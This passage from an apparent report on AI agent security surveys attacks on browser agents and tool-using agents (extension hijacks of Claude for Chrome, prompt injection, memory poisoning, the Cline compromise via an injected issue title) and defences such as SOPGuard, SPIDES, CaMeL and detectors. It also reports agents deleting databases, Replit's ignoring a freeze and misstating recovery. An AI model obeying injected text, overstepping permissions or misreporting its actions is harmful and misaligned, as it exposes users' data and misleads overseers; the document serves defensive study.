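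A browser extension with permission to read every site could already take a user's email without any help from an agent. ClaudeBleed was worse because the attacking extension needed no special permissions. Chrome asks users to approve an extension's permissions so they can judge what it might do, but an extension that can command Claude gains much of Claude's access, which the user never agreed to give it.

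In May, Anthropic stopped other programs from sending arbitrary text to Claude for Chrome by restricting them to nine fixed tasks. The security company Manifold found that another extension could still start any of these tasks by imitating the user's click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked. According to The Hacker News (2026), three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

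By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold rated the severity at 9.6. Manifold showed that it could start the tasks but did not show that it could collect what Claude read.

Manifold classified this as indirect prompt injection, but LayerX's description of ClaudeBleed as a confused deputy problem fits both cases better. The text that Claude received was one of Anthropic's own prompts and contained nothing hostile. The flaw was in deciding whose request it was, and the user's choice of Opus, Sonnet or Fable made no difference.

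Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day. Anthropic then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, for which a complete fix was still pending. It later marked its internal report as resolved, but The Hacker News found that the code in the 7 July version still accepted imitation clicks, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Manifold says the fix takes one line.

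#### BragJack

In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, which affected the AI features of Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. According to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), a malicious extension could intercept the traffic between the browser and its assistant and supply the assistant's complete instructions. Depending on the product, the extension could then read local files and browsing history, take screenshots, use the camera or microphone, or have the assistant summarise the user's emails and send them out.

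BragJack is the clearest evidence that a browser agent's privileges are dangerous even without indirect prompt injection. The attack didn't depend on the content of a web page, so a model with perfect resistance to hostile pages would still have followed the attacker's commands. The products also seem to share a weakness, since five companies had each built a powerful assistant into a browser that also runs third-party extensions.

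The response was better than in the earlier cases, at least from the two largest companies, Google and Microsoft, which issued patches. The other makers paid rewards totaling more than $20,000 for the report.

In November, Weizman reported a related flaw that reached beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. *ThisBash Escape* describes how an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. The extension could be on a different computer if both used the same Claude account, so a careless installation at home could expose an employer's laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Forever Security offers companies a product in this area, so it has an interest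 in that conclusion.

All of these attacks require a hostile extension in the user's browser, which is a real obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it used to be. Microsoft investigated malicious extensions that imitated popular AI tools and found that agentic browsers had sometimes downloaded them without the user's explicit approval. The agents evidently took the extensions' names and descriptions as genuine. An agent might therefore install the extension that later takes control of it.

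### What the browser makers have done

Google published its security design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. One part, Agent Origin Sets, is meant to limit the agent to sites related to its task. An agent filing a worker's hotel bill could then reach the hotel's site and the expense portal, but not the worker's bank. Chrome also uses a separate model to check the actions the agent proposes.

Limiting which sites the agent can access would help even when an injection succeeds, and it addresses the same-origin problem more directly than further training does. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether hostile text could influence that decision. In their tests a few weeks later, Chrome's agent still read embedded pages from other origins. A limit on sites may not prevent this if the limit treats whatever a page embeds as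 part of the task.

OpenAI has concentrated on making Atlas resist injections. In December 2025 it described this work as continuous and acknowledged that training a model can't give perfect protection. Atlas also lets users run agent mode without their logins, so the agent sees only the logged-out version of each site. An attacker then has much less to steal, but the agent can't do anything that requires an account.

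Anthropic released Claude for Chrome as a limited preview in August 2025 and published its own test results with it. Without protections, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of test cases, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AI browser extensions?* (2025). Anthropic blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks, and warns users about the risk when they let it act without asking. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), the programmer Willison credits Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the dangers, but two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed".

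The 23.6% figure is for models that Anthropic has since replaced, tested with the protections off. The 17.8% that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards in early 2026, comes from a different test, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much safer the extension has become. Both tests measure how well a model resists hostile text, so they can't detect flaws in who is allowed to command it, such as those behind ClaudeBleed and Manifold's imitation clicks.

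### Rebuilding the boundary

Trail of Bits has proposed restoring the separation between sites by having the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests only to the first origin on the list, and once a second was added it could send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

This rule is simple and would stop most of the thefts between sites described above. It would also stop the expenses assistant from working, because the assistant has to read the hotel's page and then write to the portal. Many useful tasks involve two sites, and people are likely to want an agent most for tedious copying between them.

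Wang and colleagues' proposal, SOPGuard, allows such transfers if the user approves them. It labels information with its origin and keeps the labels when the agent summarises or combines information. When the agent is about to type text into a page from a different origin, the browser asks the user first. SOPGuard reduced the leak rate on SOPBench to zero. With SOPGuard, BrowserOS completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer.

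SOPGuard has two weaknesses. It relies on the agent's own model to identify where text came from. GPT-5.4 did this accurately in tests, but a model under attack may be less reliable. SOPGuard also depends on the user paying attention to its warnings, and the worker would see one for nearly every claim because filing expenses consists of moving data between sites.

The alternative, screening pages for hostile text, did poorly. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors on their five kinds of public page, and none had low rates of both missed hostile pages and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages.

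#### Whether the same-origin policy is the right model

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient, because an agent can post a user's private account details in a public comment on the same site. They also consider it unnecessary, since many legitimate tasks require data to move between origins, such as comparing laptops from several shops in a note-taking app. They argue that a browser should track who wrote each piece of information and who may see it, even within a single page.

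The SPIDES system relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages. A shop might mark its prices as trustworthy, its customer reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as visible only to the user and the shop. The agent sees placeholders instead of the untrusted and private parts. It can use an isolated model with no tools to process the hidden text. If the agent reads untrusted text directly, it then needs the user's approval for any click or form on a trusted site. Private information can go only to origins that have permission to receive it, unless the user approves an exception.

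Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the worst-case assumption that whenever a model had read untrusted text, the attacker could choose its output. Under that assumption, between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. The agents still completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks.

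This is consistent with SOPGuard's perfect score on SOPBench, which tests only leaks between origins. Zverev and colleagues included attacks that SOPGuard was never meant to stop, such as those within a single site and those that make an agent take a harmful action without leaking anything. The comparison supports their argument that a defence based on origins alone leaves a large gap. The Instagram demonstration is an example of an attack that would get through such a defence.

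The zero for SPIDES depends on correct labels. If a shop mistakenly marks its customer reviews as trustworthy, the agent will read them as the shop's own text. The bigger difficulty is getting websites to add the labels, since they have little reason to until popular browsers use them. SPIDES also isn't designed to protect an agent from other extensions, because it assumes that the browser and the agent's software are sound.

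A cruder measure needs no one's cooperation. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate browser that doesn't share the user's cookies, and asking the user to log in there only when a task requires it. The worker could log the expenses assistant in to the portal and nothing else. A hostile hotel page might still get the assistant to leak or alter expense claims, but the assistant would have no access to the worker's bank or private email.

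## How the risks combine, and whether they are separate

The four risks differ in who has to act, how long the danger lasts and what ends it:

| | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning | Unsafe tool calls | Privileged browser automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | An outsider whose text the agent reads | An outsider or supplier who plants data | Nobody except the agent | The user, who shares the logins, and then an attacker or a mistaken agent |
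| When | During the task | Before the task, sometimes before the model's release | During the task | While the logins are active |
| Where the harmful input is | The context window | The model's weights, a document collection, saved notes or tool descriptions | Often nowhere, because the combination of calls does the harm | A web page or another extension, or nowhere |
| Access an attacker needs | A way to send an email or edit a page | A way into the training data or stored text | None in an accident | A page the agent visits, or an extension in the user's browser |
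| How long it lasts | Usually one session | Until someone removes it | As long as the agent keeps the same permissions | Until the logins end |
| What repairs it | Removing the text and starting a new session | Deleting the stored text, or retraining or replacing the model | Narrower permissions, plus backups to undo the damage | Taking the logins away from the agent |

Chu sorts attacks by the delay between planting the hostile material and the harm. That delay varies especially widely for data poisoning. An injection usually does its harm in the same run of the model or later in the same session. A poisoned note acts in a later session, and a backdoor in the weights can stay inactive indefinitely until it is triggered. Poisoned notes and poisoned weights also need different repairs, so one could reasonably count them as separate risks, making five instead of four.

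### The case for four separate risks

The argument that the risks are distinct is that each can occur without the others, each has its own point of failure, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Each risk can occur alone. Greshake and colleagues' web pages changed Bing Chat's answers without touching its training data. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned had no tools and read no hostile emails. Nobody was attacking Replit's agent when it deleted a database. Manifold's simulated clicks could start tasks in a logged-in browser without any hostile text. But browser privilege is less clearly a separate risk than the others, because a logged-in browser does no harm until an attacker or a mistaken agent misuses it.

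The risks also have different points of failure, so an investigator would look for the cause of each in a different place. Injection works because a model can't reliably identify whose instructions to follow. Poisoning happens when someone lets hostile material into the training data or a store of text. Unsafe sequences of calls get through when software checks each call without considering the earlier ones. Browser automation is risky because websites accept the agent's requests as the user's own.

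Chu's argument that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack on another has a formal version. Suppose a defence *d* inspects only one kind of data, *R*ᵢ, and an attacker puts the hostile material only in another kind, *R*ⱼ. Then:

if *R*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ = ∅, Pr(detection with *d*) = Pr(detection without *d*)

The result follows almost directly from assuming that the two kinds of data don't overlap, but in an agent they often do. If the expenses assistant saves a sentence from a hostile email as a note, the same words are in both the email and the assistant's memory, so an email filter could have prevented the poisoning. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often pass through several parts of a system.

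Only some fixes are specific to one risk. A model that ignored every injected instruction could still contain a backdoor or delete a database by mistake. But narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage from injections, backdoors and mistakes alike.

### The case for a single flaw

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web, that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways in about ten days in July 2026. The examples included Manifold's imitation clicks and an attack on an agent's memory. According to the headline, "The flaw is the same one." On this view, agents trust text too readily and have too much authority, and the attacks are different ways to exploit this flaw.

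Other evidence supports a common cause. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews attacks that Johann Rehberger published in August 2025, all of which began by exposing a language model to untrusted content. However, Rehberger specialises in prompt injection, so the series was unlikely to include many attacks of other kinds. Chu found that all the surveyed attacks on agents' use of tools had one cause, "principal trust inversion". Text from the outside world should have the least authority over an agent, but many agents treat it as if it had much more. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, and this finding covers one of them.

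The single-flaw argument doesn't fit some of its own examples well. The imitation clicks, for example, didn't mislead the model with text. One could broaden the flaw to cover any request that a system accepts without checking who made it. Training-data poisoning would still fit awkwardly, because the developer trusts the hostile text, perhaps months before anyone builds an agent on the model.

Misplaced trust and excessive authority are also separate weaknesses. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood has trusted the wrong text, but it may have no authority to act. An agent with too much authority may delete a database by mistake without ever having read text from an outside source. The damage is greatest when a system has both weaknesses.

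The risks would still be distinct even if they shared a cause. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection, SQL injection and attacks on website scripts to the same failure to separate instructions from data, yet web developers still need different fixes for SQL injection and hostile scripts. A common explanation can help designers anticipate new attacks, but it isn't enough to work out how to fix existing ones.

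### Borderline cases

An attack that uses a web page to plant a note in an agent's memory is both an indirect prompt injection and a form of data poisoning. Microsoft notes that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a separate technique. Chu points out that planting the note looks like an ordinary write to memory and using it later looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

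This case counts against any scheme that puts each attack in exactly one category. But it supports the idea of separate points of failure, because software could block the attack either when the agent reads the page or when it saves the note.

A tool description that contains an order is harder to classify. An outsider wrote the order and the agent reads it, so it counts as an injection if injections are defined by who wrote the text. It can also persist like a poisoned note, because the software may load it in every session. The user or employer chose to install the tool, so the problem also resembles a tampered software package. Removing the tool and anything it has changed matters more than naming the problem.

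Sometimes the hostile part of a tool is its code rather than its text. Chu gives the example of a connector for the Postmark email service that secretly copied outgoing messages to an outsider. Even a perfect defence against injected instructions wouldn't have helped, because the program itself did the copying. Chu compares this with an attack in which files in a programming project caused GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Both have the same label in a standard list of AI risks, but they need different controls. Checking where a connector came from might stop the Postmark theft, while isolating what an agent does with a project's files might stop the Copilot attack.

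Accidents are the clearest evidence that injection and poisoning don't cover every risk of AI agents. As far as anyone has reported, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had read no hostile instructions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, treats accidents and attacks as one challenge. Its category of "misaligned agent actions" covers bad instructions, prompt injections and errors that compound over several steps. This grouping makes sense for limiting damage, since a backup can restore a deleted database whatever caused the deletion. It is less useful for preventing incidents, because a filter for hostile text can't correct an agent's mistaken guess.

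### Ways in and what an agent can reach

The borderline cases are easier to sort if the four names don't all describe the same sort of thing. Injection and poisoning are ways to influence an agent. Its tools and browser logins determine what it can reach once someone has influenced it, or once it has made a mistake. A simple model of the expected loss from a task separates the two:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

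where *p* is the probability that the agent does something harmful that its user didn't want, and *L* is the average loss when it does. Injection, poisoning and ordinary errors raise *p*, while broad permissions and extra logins raise *L*.

A modest cut in an agent's access can reduce the expected loss more than a large improvement in its model. To use invented figures, suppose the expenses assistant has a 1% chance of going wrong on a trip. If it can lose only a €300 hotel payment, the expected loss is €3. If it can also reach an account containing €30,000, the expected loss could be as high as €300. Halving the chance of an error would reduce that to €150, while removing access to the account would reduce it to €3.

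The quantities *p* and *L* aren't fully independent. A browser lets an agent reach more and exposes it to more text from strangers, so it raises both *p* and *L*. Memory can also raise both, because it retains private information and hostile notes.

### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages that takes an attacker from first access to the final goal. Brodt and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They call hostile prompts that behave like malware "promptware", and divide an attack into seven stages:

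1. In initial access, an injection puts hostile text into the context window.
2. In privilege escalation, a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. In reconnaissance, the hostile prompt uses the model to find out what data and tools are available.
4. In persistence, the hostile text stays in the agent's memory or in a source that it will search again.
5. In command and control, the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
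6. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. In actions on objective, the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a payment.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough if the attacker wants something the model would ordinarily do. For example, an assistant that pays invoices might send money to a criminal without a jailbreak.

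They examined 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted the stages in each:

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Of the 36 cases, 22 crossed at least four stages, although the abstract gives a more cautious "at least twenty-one". None reached six. The share that spread to other systems rose from none of the three cases in 2023 to three of 12 in 2024 and eight of 21 afterwards.

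Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, attacked AI email assistants in five stages. A hostile email reached an assistant, bypassed its restrictions and remained in the store of messages that the assistant searched. The assistant then copied the hostile text into outgoing emails, which could infect other people's assistants and steal their data. Another five-stage attack, demonstrated in August 2025, began with a calendar invitation to a user of Google's assistant. The attack could operate smart-home devices and secretly film the user through Zoom.

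These counts are better evidence that the risks can combine than of how often they do. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases. Researchers may simply have published more elaborate attacks as products gained memory and tools. Brodt and colleagues also count some stages generously. They classify EchoLeak as a four-stage attack partly because the malicious email stayed in the victim's mailbox, which emails normally do.

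In the kill chain, memory poisoning can follow injection, which supports treating them as parts of the same attack. But the kill chain covers only attacks on a model in use, so it leaves out training-data poisoning and accidents. It is also somewhat encouraging for defenders, because an attack that needs several stages can fail at any of them. If an attack needed four stages and each independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

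### The Cline compromise

In February 2026, an attacker used a prompt injection against an AI agent to reach programmers who had never interacted with it. Cline is an AI coding tool that can be installed from npm, a public registry of software packages. Its developers used a separate AI agent to sort issues, or problem reports, filed on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent had permission to run commands and write and edit files.

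The security researcher Adnan Khan found that hostile text in an issue's title could take control of the agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that Khan published the finding on 9 February, after his private report got no response. It also traces the later attack to an issue whose title contained an injected instruction. The attacker obtained a token for publishing new versions of Cline and released version 2.3.0 on 17 February. Anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

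OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that an unauthorised person used a compromised token to publish the release. Outside researchers inferred the link to the issue title by reconstructing the events. Their reconstruction is persuasive because Khan had described the same weakness eight days before the release.

The number of victims is less certain. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads. The attack did reach real users, but it probably affected fewer than 4,000 machines, because one programmer may download a package several times and automated systems also download packages for testing.

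This attack is better described as indirect than direct injection, because the agent was working for Cline's developers and the attacker used it to gain authority that only the developers should have had. One could still call it direct, since the attacker's own issue started the agent.

The injection gave the attacker a way in, and the agent's permissions made the consequences far more serious than a badly sorted issue. The attack then became an ordinary compromise of the software supply chain. It reached programmers through an official package they had installed, so their own coding agents didn't have to read anything hostile. The attack didn't require poisoned training data or a logged-in browser.

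Cline's developers could have interrupted this chain without making the model better at resisting injections, either by preventing strangers from starting the agent or by denying it the ability to run commands. For the clean-up, Cline told users in its advisory to update to version 2.4.0 or later, then check separately for OpenClaw and remove it if they hadn't wanted it.

### How OWASP and NIST draw the lines

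OWASP (2025), a nonprofit organisation known for its lists of web security flaws, developed a top ten for agentic applications with more than 100 contributors. The list names problems that a developer might need to address, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attach an example to most of them. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2, instead sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goals and access. The two schemes place the risks differently:

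| Risk | OWASP's agentic list | NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection, through control of resources |
| Training-data poisoning | No entry of its own; closest to supply chain vulnerabilities | Data poisoning, through control of training data |
| Poisoned notes | Memory and context poisoning | No entry of its own; closest to indirect prompt injection |
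| Unsafe tool calls | Tool misuse, privilege abuse or cascading failures | Covered when they result from an attack |
| Privileged browser automation | No entry of its own; closest to privilege abuse | No entry of its own |
| Accidents without an attacker | Rogue agents, among others | Outside its scope |

NIST's method makes clear what access the attacker has. Someone who can edit a document an agent will read has the same capability whether they add a false fact or an instruction. By that standard, retrieval poisoning is closer to injection than to training-data poisoning. But the same attack can appear several times in NIST's index. An indirect injection, for example, might steal data, corrupt an answer or stop a system from working.

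OWASP's categories are easier to use as a checklist, but their boundaries are less consistent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under goal hijack but the GitHub MCP attack under supply chain vulnerabilities. Both attacks began with an agent reading an outsider's text, and Invariant Labs had found no flaw in GitHub's server. OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications fills one gap in the agentic list. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it includes data and model poisoning, and has separate entries for prompt injection and excessive agency.

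The biggest disagreement is about accidents. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that don't involve an adversary, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of a rogue agent. They associate that category with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which may be too strong for this case. Replit's agent ignored a freeze and made a false statement about recovering the data, but neither establishes that it meant to hide anything. Still, a company that planned its security using only NIST's taxonomy could overlook the kind of failure that shut down PocketOS.

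## Which defences work against which risk

A developer can defend an agent at several points. Training changes the model itself, detectors screen the text it reads, and some designs keep that text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Permissions, approvals and backups limit the damage when something goes wrong, and vetting keeps hostile material out of training data and memory. This is roughly how each bears on the four risks:

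| Defence | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning | Unsafe tool calls | Browser logins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Makes it less likely | Little effect | Little effect | Helps against hostile pages, not hostile extensions | Slightly less helpful answers |
| Detectors for hostile text | Stop simple attacks | Can catch planted instructions, but not false facts or backdoors | No effect | Help against simple hostile pages | False alarms and lost content |
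| Planning before reading outside text | Stops added steps, but not false values | Limits what a poisoned document can do | Helps if the rules cover the whole plan | Hard to apply to a screen | Fewer finished tasks and more computing |
| Rules checked before each action | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Stop what the rules foresee | Limit the harm | Someone has to write the rules |
| Narrow permissions and isolation | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Keep other accounts out of reach | The agent can do less |
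| Approval by a person | Depends on the person's attention | Depends on the person's attention | Depends on the person's attention | Depends on the person's attention | Interruptions |
| Backups and undo | Reverse deletions, not leaks | Can restore clean notes | Reverse deletions, not leaks | Help only where the website allows it | Storage and delays |
| Vetting data and memories | Stops injected text from lasting | Makes it less likely | Little effect | Little effect | Slower updates and forgotten details |

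### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which some sources outrank others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer, the user and finally the text that tools return. Going down the ranking, the model narrows the set of responses it may give:

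*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

where *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that the higher-ranked sources still permit, and *C*ᵢ is the set that would satisfy source *i*. The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with everything above it.

Taken literally, this rule is too permissive for an agent. Suppose the worker asks the expenses assistant to file a bill, and the hotel's email contains an instruction to send a copy of the claim to another address. The assistant can do both, so the instructions don't conflict and the rule allows the second one. A safe agent also has to recognise that the hotel has no authority to give it new tasks.

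Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple exercises. In each one, a higher-ranked message set a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a second model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break it. The second model could try several versions and revise them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept the rule. The exercises were easy apart from the conflicting messages, so a failure usually meant GPT-5-Mini had followed the wrong one. Some exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

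Across 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When human attackers adapted to the model's answers, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves about one failure in eight. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model did as well as before on science questions, but its answers won 66% of comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

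Li and colleagues argue that training alone isn't enough. Besides the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, models tend to favour the most recent text, and most tests of the ranking use trivial conflicts, such as whether to write in capitals, which are little guide to how a model would respond to a fraudulent payment request. Li and colleagues see promise in marking the source of each token in the numbers the model calculates with, as well as with labels in the text. This would make the sources easier for the model to distinguish, but wouldn't force it to treat them differently.

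Better ranking also doesn't protect against a false hotel price, a backdoor, a mistaken deletion, or commands from a browser extension that are labelled as the user's when they reach the model.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a small model that classifies text as safe or hostile before the agent reads it. Developers can add one without changing the agent's own model. The difficulty, as Li and colleagues point out, is that when hostile text is rare, most of what a detector flags will be harmless. By Bayes' rule:

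P(hostile | flagged) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of texts that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile texts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one page in 124,000 is hostile, the rate that Khodayari and Acharya found in Common Crawl, only about one flagged page in 1,250 would be hostile. Even if one email in 1,000 were hostile, about 91% of the alarms would be false. An agent reads so much text that somebody would have to deal with these alarms constantly, or the software would have to discard the flagged text.

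*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, that discard content they flag. Both removed harmless content that the agent needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed by between a quarter and a half.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to keep the useful part of a suspicious text. Before the agent acts, the software reruns the step, without carrying it out, on a version of the text with any instructions removed. If the proposed action changes, the instructions probably caused the original one. The software then removes them, keeps the facts and lets the agent carry on. In AgentDojo tests with three models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of their users' tasks while under attack. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%. The strongest of the other defences tested let through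 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks, so the gain in security was fairly modest, and the reruns take extra computing.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

Most defences look good against attacks that predate them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested how twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection hold up when the attacker knows about the defence and can keep trying. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of them. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used automated methods that revised each attack in response to the results, and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

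All the main approaches did badly against adaptive attacks. Two defences relied on prompt wording. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the best, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

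These rates come from long searches with plenty of computing power, so they don't mean that a single hostile email would usually work. The automated attacks on detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. But human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

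Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which had six rounds to improve each attack and learned only whether an attempt had succeeded. They tested ten defences with five main models. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on that model alone would have looked excellent.

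Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. Without a defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the task was open-ended, with the user telling the agent to follow whatever a document said. The pattern persisted with PIGuard, which failed under adaptive attack on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. Only 24 cases were open-ended, but the result makes sense because an attacker whose text can pass for part of the task doesn't need to write anything that looks like an attack.

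Two further tests support the same conclusion. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate on a small model, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is reliable when the developer knows exactly what it must block. It would be much harder to write one for a salary or a plan to move abroad.

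### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) starts from the assumption that outside text will sometimes fool a model. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which was to let one model plan and act while another reads untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the hotel bill, the steps would be:

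1. A "privileged" model reads the worker's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the hotel's invoice, extract the dates and amount, and fill in the claim.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as the amount.
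4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values keeps their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules and either allows or blocks the call.

An instruction in the email to send the worker's passport somewhere can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan had no access to the email. The email can only change a value the plan uses. If it supplies a false account number, a rule against paying account numbers taken from email would block the payment.

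*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL tries to prevent succeeded.

Those figures are for o3, a strong model when CaMeL came out. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. GPT-4o-mini completed 10% of travel tasks with CaMeL and 60% with DataFilter. Weaker models may be worse at writing a whole plan in advance. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on the banking or workplace chat tasks for any model, but a few did on the travel tasks, around 5% for one model.

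#### What CaMeL cannot stop

CaMeL doesn't check whether a value is true. A hotel page can still give a false price, which will go into the claim unless a rule forbids using it. A hostile review can still slant a summary, because producing the summary was part of the plan.

CaMeL also works less well when the plan depends on the text. If the worker asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list. Li and colleagues regard this as an open problem for agents that accept novel and complex requests. Agents were most exposed on these same requests in Ma and colleagues' tests, so CaMeL is less useful for the tasks that other defences protect less well.

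Information can leak through what the agent does rather than what it sends. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels. For example, if a plan visits a website only when a bank balance is above a certain amount, the site's owner can learn from a visit that the balance is above that amount. Narisetty and colleagues add that the labels depend on someone assigning them correctly at the start. If the worker pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL will treat it as the worker's own.

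CaMeL's design also assumes that the planning model is uncompromised. If that model contained a backdoor and the worker's request included the trigger, the hostile step would be in the plan from the start. CaMeL's rules might still block the step, but separating planning from reading wouldn't help.

Existing agents would need substantial rebuilding to adopt CaMeL, because it replaces the ordinary agent loop. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the use of Python, which makes plans hard to analyse, and recommends a language designed for security.

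### Successors to CaMeL

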